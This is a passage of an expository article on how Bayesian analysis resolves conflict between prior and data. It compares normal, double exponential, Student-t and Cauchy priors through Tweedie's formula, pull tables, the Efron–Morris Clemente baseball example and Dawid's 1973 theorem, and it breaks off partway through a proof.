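# Heavy-tailed priors and how Bayesian analysis resolves conflict between prior and data

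## What conflict between prior and data is, and the four ways it can end

Bayesian analysis expresses uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and revises that distribution as data arrive. The *prior* distribution describes what an analyst believes about the quantity before seeing the data. The *likelihood* gives, for each possible value of the quantity, how probable the observed data would be if that value were true. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two and rescales the product so that its total probability is one. This gives the *posterior* distribution, which describes what the analyst believes after seeing the data. The US FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a draft guidance for industry, describes the same approach for drug trials, where the prior represents what companies knew about a treatment before the study.

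Prior and data *conflict* when the values that are plausible under the prior lie far from those that the data make plausible. The posterior then depends on the tails of the two distributions, the regions far from their centres, which analysts tend to think about least. Usually prior and data roughly agree, and the exact shape of either distribution hardly affects the answer. Conflict matters most where data are scarce and the prior comes from expert judgement, as with estimates of rare catastrophes.

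A *location parameter* shifts a distribution along the number line without changing its shape. An example is the true weight of an object when each weighing equals the true weight plus a random error. A *quantile* is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. The density of a distribution is the height of its curve, and tails differ in how fast that height falls. A normal density falls like exp(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the centre in standard deviations. The Student-t is also bell-shaped, but far from the centre its density falls only as a power of the distance, z to the power −(d + 1). The number d is its *degrees of freedom*, and the lower it is, the heavier the tail. With d = 1 the distribution is called the Cauchy, and as d grows it approaches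 the normal. A distribution is *light-tailed* if its density falls at least exponentially and *heavy-tailed* if its density falls more slowly.

Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for prior-data conflict*, distinguish conflict from a failure of the model for the data. If the data are surprising under every parameter value, the data model is wrong and must be replaced. In a conflict, some values fit the data well but the prior gives them little probability, and enough further data can outweigh the prior. An undated blog post, *It's not "prior-data conflict"*, objects to the name, arguing that the clash is between a prior model and a data model. Its example is a jump in Mississippi's school test scores, set against a history of large claimed gains that disappeared after careful investigation. The objection is fair, because the likelihood rests on an assumption about how far observations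 stray from the truth, and an analyst can get that assumption wrong just as easily as the prior.

A prior can conflict with the data because its centre is in the wrong place or because it is too narrow. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, distinguishes an analyst who was moderately confident but badly misplaced the prior's centre from one who misplaced it less but made the prior far too narrow. A change to the prior's tails that handles the first mistake may not handle the second.

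### One surprising observation

In the standard example, a single location parameter θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the one observation, x = 6, has normal error with standard deviation 1. The posterior is then also normal, and its mean is an average of the prior mean and the observation, each weighted by the reciprocal of its variance. The weights here are equal, so the posterior mean is 3. The posterior variance is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the standard deviation is 0.71 and the 95% credible interval runs from about 1.6 to 4.4.

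The prior gave values of θ above 3 a probability of little more than one in a thousand, and if θ were 3, an observation of 6 or more would have been just as improbable. The posterior nevertheless peaks at 3, and it is narrower than either the prior or the likelihood. It would have been just as narrow if the observation had been 0, in perfect agreement with the prior, because the posterior variance in this model does not depend on x.

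The result comes from multiplying the densities. At θ = 0 the prior is at its peak, but the likelihood has fallen from its own peak by a factor of e¹⁸, about 66 million. At θ = 6 the likelihood is at its peak and the prior has fallen by the same factor. At θ = 3 each curve has fallen by a factor of only 90, so their product has fallen by a factor of about 8,100, compared with 66 million at either end. The midpoint therefore has about 8,100 times the posterior density of either end. Gagnon calls the result an undesirable compromise, since the posterior is consistent with neither source. In what follows, *compromise* means a posterior concentrated between prior and data, on values that neither supports.

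Evans and Moshonov are right that data can overcome a conflict, but the quantity needed may be far more than anyone has. Suppose four observations average 6, which halves the standard deviation of the error to 0.5. The data now have four times the weight of the prior, and the posterior mean moves to 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.45. The posterior mean is still 2.4 error standard deviations below the observed average, and it is now 4.8 prior standard deviations from the prior mean. The *pull* of the prior is the distance by which it moves the posterior mean away from the value the data alone suggest. With n observations averaging 6, each with error variance 1, the pull is 6/(n + 1). It takes 34 such observations before the pull is smaller than one standard error of their average.

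In one dimension, a graph will usually show the conflict. *A limit result for the prior predictive* describes it intuitively as the likelihood being relatively high where the prior is relatively low. A more formal check measures how surprising the observation is, given the prior and the data model together. In the example, these imply that x, before it is observed, has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. A value of 6 is 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of a value at least that extreme is about 1 in 45,000. Halving the error standard deviation lowers that chance to about 1 in 12 million, so more precise data make the conflict more severe while the normal analysis gives a narrower posterior.

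*Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) applies this check to simulated data. With a prior centred at 0.5 and 20 observations drawn around a true value of 4, the result was 0.0005, against 0.81 for a data set that agreed with the same prior. Modest changes to the prior greatly affected the analysis in the first case but made little difference in the second. According to *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026), as the amount of data grows, the check comes to measure how far out in the tails of the prior the true value lies, and a small result is a sign that the prior may need changing. The check doesn't determine what to change, and an analyst who picks a new prior after seeing the data can easily determine the result by that choice, whereas a heavy-tailed prior settles the response to conflict beforehand.

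### Why a wider normal prior is no cure

A natural reaction to the example is to say that the prior was too confident, and to widen it. Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, explain why this misses the point. For a normal prior with mean M and variance σ₀², and an observation with error variance 1, the posterior mean is

x + (M − x)/(1 + σ₀²).

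The prior moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the distance between x and M, however large that distance is. Raising the prior standard deviation from 1 to 3 cuts the fraction from one half to one tenth. The pull drops from 3 to 0.6 at x = 6, but it also drops from 0.5 to 0.1 at x = 1, an observation consistent with the original prior. The original prior carries as much information as one observation, and the wider prior carries one ninth of that. The 95% credible interval is now 3.7 wide, compared with 2.8 under the original prior and 3.9 with no prior information. Widening the prior therefore discards nearly all of its information in ordinary cases, and the pull still grows without limit, reaching 6 at x = 60.

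Pericchi and Pérez illustrate the difficulty with a baseball example, which the statistician Bradley Efron had called "the Clemente problem". Efron and Carl Morris used the batting averages of 18 players over their first 45 turns at bat in 1970 to predict their averages for the rest of the season. They centred the prior on the group average, which moved every player's estimate about 79% of the way towards it (on a transformed scale that makes the errors roughly normal). This improved the predictions overall. But Roberto Clemente, who had hit 0.400 when the group average was 0.265, received a prediction of 0.290, and he went on to hit 0.346.

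The prediction for Clemente was 0.056 too low, but his own early average of 0.400 was 0.054 too high, so ignoring the group information would have been hardly more accurate. The example does show that the rule is rigid, since it treats the best batter on the list exactly as it treats the most ordinary one.

Pericchi and Pérez argue that this rigidity follows logically from the assumptions, so the only coherent way to avoid it is to change them. They offer two ways to do so. One keeps the normal prior but treats errors on exceptional cases as more serious, multiplying the squared error by the ratio of a Cauchy density to the normal one. The other keeps the ordinary squared error and replaces the normal prior with the Cauchy. Both give the same estimate, because the normal density cancels when the weighted error is multiplied by the normal prior. An analyst who finds it hard to say how heavy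 a tail should be can therefore ask instead how much worse it would be to miss an exceptional case than an ordinary one.

### The four outcomes

The compromise in the example arose because the prior and the errors in the data both have normal densities, which fall steeply. Six units from its centre, a normal density with standard deviation 1 has fallen by a factor of 66 million, while a Cauchy density of scale 1 has fallen by a factor of 37. Replacing the normal with a Cauchy for the prior, for the errors, or for both gives the other three ways a conflict can end. The blog post *Bayesian surprise* sets out all four combinations for a single very large observation.

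With a Cauchy prior and normal errors, the data override the prior. The model allows θ to be far from 0 occasionally, but it almost rules out an observation far from θ. A very large x therefore implies that θ is also large, and the posterior concentrates around x. Here, *override* means that one source loses all influence on the posterior as the conflict grows, which the literature calls rejection of that source.

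With a normal prior and Cauchy errors, the prior overrides the data when the two conflict. This model allows for occasional very large errors in the observations but makes it very unlikely that θ is far from 0. An observation far from 0 therefore has little influence and the posterior stays near 0, much as a laboratory would disregard a physically absurd instrument reading.

With a Cauchy prior and a Cauchy likelihood, both explanations remain plausible. The posterior has two peaks, one near 0 and one near x, with a dip between them. At the midpoint of the example, each density has fallen by a factor of 10, so their product has fallen by a factor of 100, compared with 37 at 0 or x. The posterior mean is 3, as in the normal analysis, but here it averages two rival explanations and describes neither well, so reporting only the mean hides the conflict.

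With normal distributions on both sides, the analysis averages the two sources.

The source with the heavier tail gives way because a heavy tail is an assumption that the source is occasionally very wrong, and a conflict is the kind of occasion when that assumption matters. In each of the four cases, the outcome follows from Bayes' theorem and the distributions the analyst chose, with no special rule for outliers. Less extreme choices lead to intermediate results, and the same example with other priors shows how the pull changes with the shape of the tail.

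The right outcome depends on what the analyst believes about the two sources. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, a review of fifty years of work, O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) regard the compromise as unrealistic when it leaves the posterior in conflict with the sources themselves. Gagnon goes further and counts a conflict as resolved only when the analysis discards the prior, though he states that he assumes a correct data model and trustworthy data. That assumption is the first thing to question when the data are a handful of doubtful reports. The compromise is right for someone who believes that both the prior and the errors are normal, even four or more standard deviations out. That person should answer 3 and accept that something very rare has happened. But few people have such exact beliefs about events that far out, and most who use normal distributions chose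 them for convenience.

Statisticians can build doubt about an informative prior into the prior itself. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes priors built from earlier trials and adds a second, much vaguer component to them. The weight of this component, w, is the prior probability that the earlier trials are not relevant to the new one. The informative component keeps most of its weight if the new data agree with the old, but the weight shifts to the vague component if they conflict. A wide distribution can therefore help when it is added to the informative prior instead of replacing it.

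### Where the idea came from

The idea that a Bayesian analysis could discard a source automatically goes back to the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who wrote about outliers in 1961. He supposed that each observation has its own unknown variance. An observation far from the rest then suggests that its own variance is large, so it deserves little weight. *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013) recounts the conclusion that the influence of outliers becomes negligible as their distance from the other observations grows without limit.

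In the modern form of the argument, each unknown variance has an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice for variances, with typical size 1 and d degrees of freedom. An observation's weight is the reciprocal of its variance, and for an observation at distance r from θ the expected weight is (d + 1)/(d + r²). Its pull on the estimate is this weight times the distance, r(d + 1)/(d + r²). For d = 4, the pull is 1 at a distance of 1, peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2, and falls to 0.75 at 6 and 0.08 at 60. If the variance were known to be 1, the pull at 60 would be 60. Averaging the normal distribution over the unknown variance gives exactly the Student-t with d degrees of freedom, so assuming this heavy-tailed distribution is equivalent to assuming a normal distribution with this uncertain variance.

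The same algebra applies to a prior, which is also a statement about θ with a stated precision that may be wrong. Dennis Lindley used this idea in 1968 in an approximate analysis of a Student-t prior. In 1973, Philip Dawid proved a theorem on the conditions under which the prior or the data overrides the other.

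## How tail shape sets the pull of the prior

Dawid's theorem concerns conflicts that grow without limit, but real conflicts are finite. When the error in the observation is normal, a short formula gives the pull of any prior at any observation. We can also use it to compare priors that are alike over ordinary values and differ only in their tails.

### A formula for the pull

Suppose that an observation x equals the unknown θ plus a normal error with variance σ². The prior and the error together imply a distribution for x before anyone observes it. Its density, the *marginal density* m(x), averages the error density over the prior:

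m(x) = ∫ f(x | θ) π(θ) dθ

Here π(θ) is the prior density and f(x | θ) is the normal density with centre θ and variance σ².

The formula comes from differentiating m with respect to x. The slope of the normal density f(x | θ) is the density itself multiplied by (θ − x)/σ², so

m′(x) = ∫ ((θ − x)/σ²) f(x | θ) π(θ) dθ

Dividing both sides by m(x) turns f(x | θ)π(θ) into the posterior density, by Bayes' theorem. The right-hand side is then the posterior average of (θ − x)/σ², and the left-hand side is the slope of log m. Multiplying by σ² and adding x gives

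posterior mean = x + σ² × (slope of log m at x)

Differentiating a second time gives

posterior variance = σ² + σ⁴ × (second derivative of log m at x)

With no prior information the mean would be x and the variance σ², so the prior contributes only the two added terms. Torres (2026), in *Tweedie Calculus*, describes the first term as a correction that moves the observation towards regions where observations are more probable. The correction is large if the errors are large or if log m is steep at x.

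For a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², m is normal with variance σ² + τ². The slope of log m is −x/(σ² + τ²), and the pull is the fixed fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of x, as in the earlier example. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026), a review of such methods in economics, notes that the normal is the only distribution on the real line whose log density is quadratic. Since m can be normal only if the prior is, only a normal prior gives a pull that is a fixed fraction of the distance.

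According to Torres, the formula appeared in print in 1926 in a paper by the astronomer Frank Dyson, who attributed it to Arthur Eddington. Herbert Robbins published it again in 1956 and credited Maurice Tweedie, whose name it now usually carries. Pericchi and Adrian Smith derived exact relationships of this kind for a normal location parameter in 1992. *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula* (2025) stresses that the prior does not appear in the formula, which helped make it popular. A statistician with thousands of similar quantities to estimate can work out m from the observations without specifying a prior. An analyst with only one quantity and an elicited prior has to calculate m from that prior.

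For that analyst, a second version of the formula is more useful. The product f(x | θ)π(θ) falls to zero at both ends of the line, so its slope with respect to θ integrates to zero. Writing out that slope and dividing by m(x) gives

x − posterior mean = σ² × (posterior average of the steepness of log π)

where the steepness is the rate at which log π falls as θ increases. The left-hand side is the pull. So the pull depends on how steeply the log of the prior falls in the region where the posterior lies, and the size of the prior density there doesn't matter. A prior can give a region very little probability and still exert almost no pull in it, provided that it is nearly flat there.

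Both versions require normal errors. Counts of rare events need a different treatment.

### Four priors with the same quartiles

The quartiles of a distribution are its 25% and 75% quantiles, so half the probability lies between them. Take a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whose quartiles are −0.67 and 0.67, and three other priors centred at 0 with the same quartiles. An expert who states only this median and these quartiles gives no reason to prefer one of the four.

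The Laplace, or *double exponential*, distribution has a density proportional to exp(−|θ|/b), so its log density falls linearly on each side of the centre. The scales used here are b = 0.97 for the Laplace, 0.91 for the Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom, and 0.67 for the Cauchy. The steepness of each distribution's log density explains how it behaves.

For the normal prior, the steepness is θ/τ², which grows in proportion to θ. The pull therefore grows without limit.

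For the double exponential, the steepness is 1/b to the right of the centre and −1/b to the left. The pull is σ²/b times the difference between the posterior probabilities that θ is positive and that it is negative. Once the observation is far enough out to settle the sign of θ, that difference is 1 in size and the pull stays at σ²/b. The prior therefore has bounded influence, meaning that it still moves the estimate when the observation is far out, but never by more than σ²/b.

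For a Student-t with d degrees of freedom and scale s, the steepness is (d + 1)θ/(ds² + θ²). It rises at first, reaches a maximum at θ = s√d, and then falls towards zero. Far from the centre, the posterior sits close to x and the pull is approximately

(d + 1)σ²/x

For the Cauchy this is about 2σ²/x, which does not depend on the scale s. Far out, the degrees of freedom are the only feature of a t prior that affects its pull. The scale determines how far out the observation has to be before the expression applies.

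The table gives the pull of each prior when the error variance is 1, with the posterior standard deviation in brackets.

| Observation x | Normal | Double exponential | Student-t, d = 4 | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (0.71) | 0.51 (0.74) | 0.51 (0.72) | 0.56 (0.71) |
| 3 | 1.50 (0.71) | 1.00 (0.97) | 1.18 (0.93) | 0.87 (1.10) |
| 6 | 3.00 (0.71) | 1.03 (1.00) | 0.88 (1.07) | 0.36 (1.04) |
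| 20 | 10.00 (0.71) | 1.03 (1.00) | 0.25 (1.01) | 0.10 (1.00) |

At x = 1, where prior and data agree, the four priors give nearly the same answer. At x = 6, the posterior means are 3.00, 4.97, 5.12 and 5.64. Although the normal and Cauchy priors have the same quartiles, an analyst who chose the normal for convenience would report 3, while one who chose the Cauchy would report a value close to the observation.

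The pull of a t prior rises and then falls as x grows. The Cauchy's pull peaks at about 0.94 when x is about 2.4, and the pull of the t with 4 degrees of freedom peaks at about 1.2 between x = 3 and x = 4. The approximation (d + 1)σ²/x is poor near these peaks but improves farther out. For d = 4, it gives 1.67 at x = 3, where the true pull is 1.18, and 0.83 at x = 6, where the true pull is 0.88.

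At x = 3 the double exponential pulls less than the t, although its tail is lighter. Tail weight describes how a prior behaves very far from its centre, and 3 is not far enough out. The double exponential gives values more than 3 from the centre a prior probability of 4.6%, against 3.0% for the t. For values more than 6 from the centre, the t gives the higher probability, 0.27% against 0.21%. So the prior with the heavier tail doesn't always have less influence in a conflict of ordinary size.

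The drawback of the Cauchy's small pull is that it gives a probability of 14% to values more than 3 from the centre and 7% to values more than 6 from it, while the normal gives 0.27% and about two in a billion. Many experts would find the normal's figures too small, but some would also find the Cauchy's too large. Pericchi and Pérez point out that matching the quartiles also makes the heavy-tailed priors pull ordinary observations more strongly than the normal does. The Cauchy has to put half of its probability between the same two points while leaving more for the tails, so it has a taller, narrower peak. In this example, it moves an observation close to the centre 60% of the way towards the prior mean, while the normal moves it 50%.

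The pull is proportional to σ², so more precise data shrink it under every prior, though not equally. Suppose again that four observations average 6, so σ² for the average is 0.25. The normal prior still moves the estimate by 1.2, the double exponential by about 0.26, and the Cauchy by less than 0.1.

Each entry in the table requires an integral, which several authors have found ways to avoid. Nason, in *On the sum of t and Gaussian random variables*, derived the exact density of the sum of a normal variable and a Student-t variable with an odd number of degrees of freedom, starting at three. This density is the marginal m for such a prior, and its slope gives the pull directly. Cook (2010), in *Asymptotic results for Normal-Cauchy model*, proved results for the posterior mean under a Cauchy prior when the observed average is large. *The Horseshoe+ Estimator of Ultra-Sparse Signals* (2015)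 states more generally that, for priors whose tails fall as a power of the distance, the gap between the posterior mean and the observation vanishes as the observation grows.

*Breakdown-Resistant Hierarchical Bayesian Calibration for Multi-Center Clinical Trials* (Kadhem, 2026) pools laboratories that measure the same quantity with different instruments, to estimate how far each is from the others. Under a normal prior, one faulty laboratory can shift the common mean without limit, and the common mean then pulls the estimates for all the sound laboratories with it. Kadhem replaces the normal prior with a double exponential one and uses the posterior median. In simulations with heavy contamination, the credible intervals for the sound laboratories contained the true value 94% to 98% of the time, while the intervals from the normal model never did. This is a good case for limiting the pull,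 but Kadhem is wrong that the posterior mean under a t prior remains a linear function of the data, with unbounded influence. That is true only of the normal prior. In the table, the pull of the t falls from 1.18 at x = 3 to 0.25 at x = 20.

### Why surprise weakens a heavy-tailed prior

A Student-t prior for θ, like the errors in de Finetti's account of outliers, is equivalent to a normal distribution with unknown variance. Here the normal has mean 0, and its variance v has an inverse-gamma distribution. Such a distribution is called a *scale mixture of normals*. Choy and Smith (1997), in *On Robust Analysis of a Normal Location Parameter*, note that the double exponential is also a scale mixture of normals. In that case, the normal's variance has an exponential distribution.

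If v were known, the prior would be normal and its pull would be x times σ²/(σ² + v). But v is unknown, and x is the only evidence about it. With an error variance of 1, x has variance 1 + v, so an observation of 6 is over 1,100 times as probable if v is 35 as if v is 1. The inverse-gamma distribution gives large variances a small but not negligible probability, so such an observation shifts the posterior for v toward large values, which weakens the pull.

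This reasoning also explains why the three kinds of pull differ. The pull is x times the posterior average of σ²/(σ² + v), so for each entry in the table there is an equivalent variance, the single value of v that would give the same pull. For the Cauchy prior it is 0.77 at x = 1, less than the variance of the matched normal prior. It is 2.5 at x = 3, 16 at x = 6 and 198 at x = 20. It grows roughly as x²/2, faster than x itself, so the pull declines. For the double exponential the equivalent variance is only 4.8 at x = 6 and 18 at x = 20, because the exponential distribution makes very large variances too improbable. It grows in proportion to x, which is just enough to hold the pull constant. For the normal prior the variance is fixed at 1, so the pull grows with x.

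Engineers at Meta use this construction to correct the results of online experiments. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the bias that arises when a company launches the product changes with the largest measured effects. These measurements tend to be too high because lucky errors helped the changes get selected. The prior for each effect is normal, and its variance is the product of two terms. One term is common to all experiments and comes from past results. The other is specific to each experiment and has an inverse-gamma distribution, which makes the overall prior a Cauchy.

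To avoid heavy computation, Mudd and colleagues do not average over the second term. They put the measured effect in place of the true one and fix the term at its most probable value. When the common variance is τ, the resulting pull is

4σ²x/(x² + τ + 4σ²)

which falls to zero for large x, while the pull under a fixed normal prior grows in proportion to x. The shortcut has a cost. For a large observation it gives the prior a variance of about x²/4, where the exact Cauchy analysis is equivalent to about x²/2, so the pull is about twice as large as it should be. With σ² and τ both equal to 1, it is 0.20 at x = 20 instead of 0.10. Since both are small, the difference hardly matters for extreme results.

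With a heavy-tailed prior, the correction for lucky winners leaves the biggest winners almost unchanged. This is right if the errors are normal, because luck can easily produce a result two standard errors out but hardly one that is ten standard errors out. If a logging fault can produce a false reading of any size, this argument fails, and the model for the errors needs a heavy tail as well.

### Two peaks and a rise in uncertainty

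Between agreement and extreme conflict, neither the prior nor the data clearly dominates the posterior. The table shows a sign of this under the Cauchy prior, where the posterior standard deviation at x = 3 is 1.10, more than the error in the observation alone. The posterior variance peaks at about 1.26 when x is near 3.5, then falls back towards 1. The variance formula allows this because log m curves upwards in the tails of a heavy-tailed distribution, so its second derivative is positive there. Under a normal prior, log m always curves downwards, so the prior always reduces the variance, however badly it conflicts with the data.

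In some cases the posterior splits into two peaks. With a Cauchy prior of scale γ, *Bayesian surprise* finds the peaks by setting the slope of the log posterior to zero. The blog post does this for a scale and an error variance of 1, and in general the equation is

x − θ = 2σ²θ/(γ² + θ²)

This is a cubic equation in θ, so it has either one solution or three. When there are three, the outer two are peaks and the middle one is the low point between them. Three solutions are possible only if γ is less than σ/2. For a t prior with d degrees of freedom and scale s, they are possible only if s² < (d + 1)σ²/(8d), which for d = 4 means that s is less than about 0.40σ. The posterior can therefore have two peaks only if the prior is narrow compared with the error in the data. The Cauchy and t priors in the table are wider than this, so their posteriors have a single peak at every x. Normal and double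 exponential priors never produce a second peak when the errors are normal, because neither log density ever curves upwards.

A narrow prior arises when earlier work has measured a quantity well, and a crude new measurement may then disagree with it. Suppose the Cauchy prior is centered at 0 with a scale of 0.01, the error standard deviation is 1, and the observation is 4. The posterior has a very sharp peak at almost exactly 0 and a broad one at 3.41, with a low point between them at 0.59. About 35% of the probability lies below 0.59 and 65% above it. The posterior mean is 2.19 and the standard deviation is 1.82.

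As in the example with a Cauchy prior and Cauchy errors, the posterior mean describes neither explanation well, since only 13% of the posterior probability lies within half a unit of it. A better summary is that there is about a one-in-three chance that the earlier work was right and the new measurement is off by four standard errors, and about a two-in-three chance that the true value is around 3 or 4.

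With the same prior, the posterior variance is about 0.06 at x = 2, because the analysis attributes the discrepancy to measurement error. It rises to 3.3 at x = 4 and falls to about 1.1 at x = 6, where the prior has almost no influence. O'Hagan drew attention to this peak in a 1981 note titled *A Moment of Indecision*. A posterior that widens after an observation therefore doesn't necessarily mean the analyst made a mistake, since the observation has cast doubt on something that seemed settled.

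Tsai-Hung Fan's doctoral thesis at Purdue University, supervised by James Berger, examined when the posterior under a t prior has two peaks and gave a sufficient condition for it to have only one. The thesis, *Convolution of t-densities with application to Bayesian inference for a normal mean and scientific reporting*, also recommends reporting results as contour graphs, which show how the posterior mean and variance change with the prior's parameters. *Behaviour of the Posterior Distribution and Inferences for a Normal Mean* (Fan and Berger, 1992) continued the work on t priors. Contour graphs are especially useful in a moderate conflict, where a small change in the prior's scale can move much of the probability from one peak to the other. In the example above, doubling the prior scale from 0.01 to 0.02 would roughly halve the weight of the peak at 0 relative to the other peak.

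### The Clemente problem in numbers

The baseball data show how much these choices matter with real observations. Pericchi and Pérez predicted the 18 players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season under several priors, matching the quartiles of the first three as above. They then did the same with models that also treat the group's centre and spread as unknown. The table gives the prediction for Clemente, who went on to hit 0.346, and the mean squared error over all 18 players, multiplied by 1,000.

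| Method | Clemente | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's own early average | 0.400 | 4.184 |
| Group average for everyone | 0.265 | 1.348 |
| Normal prior | 0.290 | 1.196 |
| Double exponential prior | 0.304 | 1.187 |
| Cauchy prior | 0.314 | 1.137 |
| Normal, unknown centre and spread | 0.282 | 1.198 |
| Double exponential, unknown centre and spread | 0.298 | 1.168 |
| Cauchy, unknown centre and scale | 0.291 | 1.108 |
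| Cauchy, unknown centre and squared scale | 0.309 | 1.117 |

Pericchi and Pérez conclude that heavy-tailed priors predict exceptional players more accurately and also reduce the total error. A Cauchy prior with the same quartiles as the normal prior predicts a batting average of 0.314 for Clemente. It reduces the error on him by a little under half and the total error by 5%.

Although the Cauchy prior has the smaller total squared error, its prediction is closer than the normal's to the final average for only five players. It is further away for eleven and equally close for two. The improvement comes entirely from Clemente, and over the other 17 players the Cauchy's squared error is about 6% larger than the normal's. The Cauchy does better on Max Alvis, who started at 0.156 and finished at 0.200, and worse on Thurman Munson, who started at 0.178 and finished at 0.316. The predictions use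 only the first 45 turns at bat, when the two players had almost the same average. A heavy-tailed prior pulls an extreme start less strongly towards the centre, which helps when the player really is extreme and hurts when he was only lucky or unlucky.

Clemente was also not very far out. On the transformed scale, where the error standard deviation is 1, he was 1.97 above the group average. The prior standard deviation was 0.51, so the marginal standard deviation of an observation was 1.12, which put Clemente 1.75 marginal standard deviations above the average. The best of 18 players drawn from the normal model would on average be about 1.8 above it, so his result was not surprising under that model. We know he was exceptional from the rest of his career, which none of the priors took into account.

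This explains why the predictions differ so little. The double exponential's pull cannot exceed 2.0 in this example, and at Clemente's distance it was only 1.35, against 1.56 for the normal and 1.21 for the Cauchy. At that distance the pull of a t prior has not yet begun to fall steeply. Matched Cauchy priors pull ordinary cases harder than normal priors do when the prior is about as wide as the error. Here the prior is half as wide, and near the centre the Cauchy moves players about 76% of the way to the group average, slightly less than the normal's 79%. Don Kessinger started at 0.289 and was estimated at 0.270 under the Cauchy and 0.269 under the normal.

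The model with the lowest total error estimates only 0.291 for Clemente, almost the same as the normal prior's 0.290, so it hardly alleviates the problem it was meant to solve. Its prior has even heavier tails than the Cauchy, but it also has an infinitely high peak at the group average, which pulls a player's estimate strongly toward that average unless the player is clearly far from it. The related model with the unknown squared scale has no such peak and estimates 0.309 for Clemente, with almost the same total error.

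Pericchi and Pérez put more weight on the prediction intervals. The 80% interval for Clemente's final average included 0.346 under the simple Cauchy prior and the two extended Cauchy models, but not under the others. Two standard measures of predictive fit slightly favoured the normal models, but the differences were far smaller than their standard errors. Pericchi and Pérez treat this as a failure of the measures, but it is at least as plausible that 18 players, of whom only one or two may be exceptional, provide too little information to distinguish between different prior tails.

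## The theorems that say which source is overridden

Clemente's start to the season was too ordinary for the tails of the prior to matter much. The tails matter more as the distance between prior and data grows, and in the limit they determine which source keeps its influence. Dawid's 1973 theorem describes this limit for a location parameter, with the number of observations fixed while the conflict grows. Desgagné, who extended such results to models where the spread of the errors is also unknown, points out that this is not a large-sample limit.

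### Dawid's three conditions

The observation is x = θ + e, where the error e has density f and θ has prior density π, so the likelihood is f(x − θ). *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) gives Dawid's conditions for the case x → ∞. Two of the conditions concern only the errors, and the third compares the errors with the prior.

The flatness condition concerns shifts of a fixed size. For any distance h and any small number ε, there must be a point beyond which

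|f(y′) − f(y)| < ε f(y) whenever |y′ − y| < h

Far enough out, a shift of h changes the density by a negligible fraction. The Cauchy density with scale 1 meets this condition. Moving from 10 to 9 raises it by 23%, but moving from 100 to 99 raises it by only 2%. The normal density does not meet it, because the same shift changes the density by a larger factor farther out. Moving from 10 to 9 multiplies it by about 13,000, and moving from 100 to 99 multiplies it by more than 10⁴³.

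The no-regrowth condition requires numbers B and M such that

0 < f(y′) < M f(y) whenever y′ > y > B

Once the density has fallen, it can't rise again by more than a fixed factor. This rules out, for example, a density with bumps that recur ever farther out and grow ever taller relative to the valleys between them. Any density that falls steadily in its tail meets the condition.

The finite-average condition brings in the prior. Let k(θ) be the largest value, over all y, of the ratio f(y − θ)/f(y). It measures how much better a shift of θ could ever explain an observation than no shift at all. Dawid requires that its average over the prior be finite:

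∫ k(θ) π(θ) dθ < ∞

For Cauchy errors, k(θ) grows like θ², so the prior must have a finite variance. For Student-t errors with d degrees of freedom, k(θ) grows like |θ|^(d + 1), so the prior must have a finite moment of order d + 1. In both cases, the prior must give very little probability to the distant values of θ that would explain the observation without a large error.

Under these conditions, the posterior density converges to the prior density as x grows. To see why, divide the numerator and denominator of Bayes' theorem by f(x):

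posterior density at θ = π(θ) r(θ) / ∫ π(t) r(t) dt, where r(θ) = f(x − θ)/f(x)

By the flatness condition, r(θ) approaches 1 for every fixed θ. An observation far enough out is about equally improbable under every value of θ to which the prior gives appreciable probability, so it does little to distinguish among them. The denominator is the average of r over the prior, and it also approaches 1. Distant values of θ could keep this average from approaching 1, but the finite-average condition prevents that because r(θ) never exceeds k(θ). The posterior density therefore approaches the prior density π(θ).

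### Exchanging the prior and the data

In the equation x = θ + e, the parameter θ and the error e are both unknown numbers with known distributions, and we observe only their sum. Given x, the density of the error is proportional to f(e) π(x − e). This is the posterior density θ would have if f were the prior and π were the error density. So swapping the two densities also swaps which source is overridden.

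Suppose the errors are normal and the prior is Cauchy. Dawid's theorem, with the roles of prior and error exchanged, implies that the posterior density of the error converges to f as x grows. In the limit, x gives no information about the error, so θ is distributed as x minus an error drawn from f. This is the same posterior a uniform prior would give, which means the data have overridden the Cauchy prior.

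Each pull in the earlier table is x minus the posterior mean of θ, which equals the posterior mean of the error. By the exchange, each entry is therefore also the posterior mean of θ in the reversed problem, where the prior is normal with standard deviation 1 and the errors have the distribution named at the top of the column. With Cauchy errors, an observation of 20 moves the estimate less than an observation of 3 does, because the analysis attributes almost all of the 20 to error.

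### Why the lighter tail prevails

A shorter argument shows the mechanism more directly, under weaker assumptions about the prior. Suppose that both densities are symmetric and decrease away from 0, and that f has a power tail, falling like x to the power −ρ. Then, as x grows, f(x/2)/f(x) approaches 2 to the power ρ, which is 4 for the Cauchy. Suppose also that the prior has a lighter tail than f, so that π(x)/f(x) approaches 0. The aim is to show that m(x)/f(x) approaches 1, where m is the marginal density of the observation.

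Split the integral for m(x)/f(x) at θ = x/2.

For θ below x/2, the error x − θ is larger than x/2, so f(x − θ)/f(x) is at most f(x/2)/f(x), which stays below a fixed bound. Since f(x − θ)/f(x) also approaches 1 for each fixed θ, this part of the integral approaches the total probability of the prior, which is 1.

For θ above x/2, the prior density is at most π(x/2) and the error density integrates to at most 1, so this part is at most π(x/2)/f(x). That bound equals π(x/2)/f(x/2) times f(x/2)/f(x). The first factor approaches 0 and the second stays bounded, so their product approaches 0.

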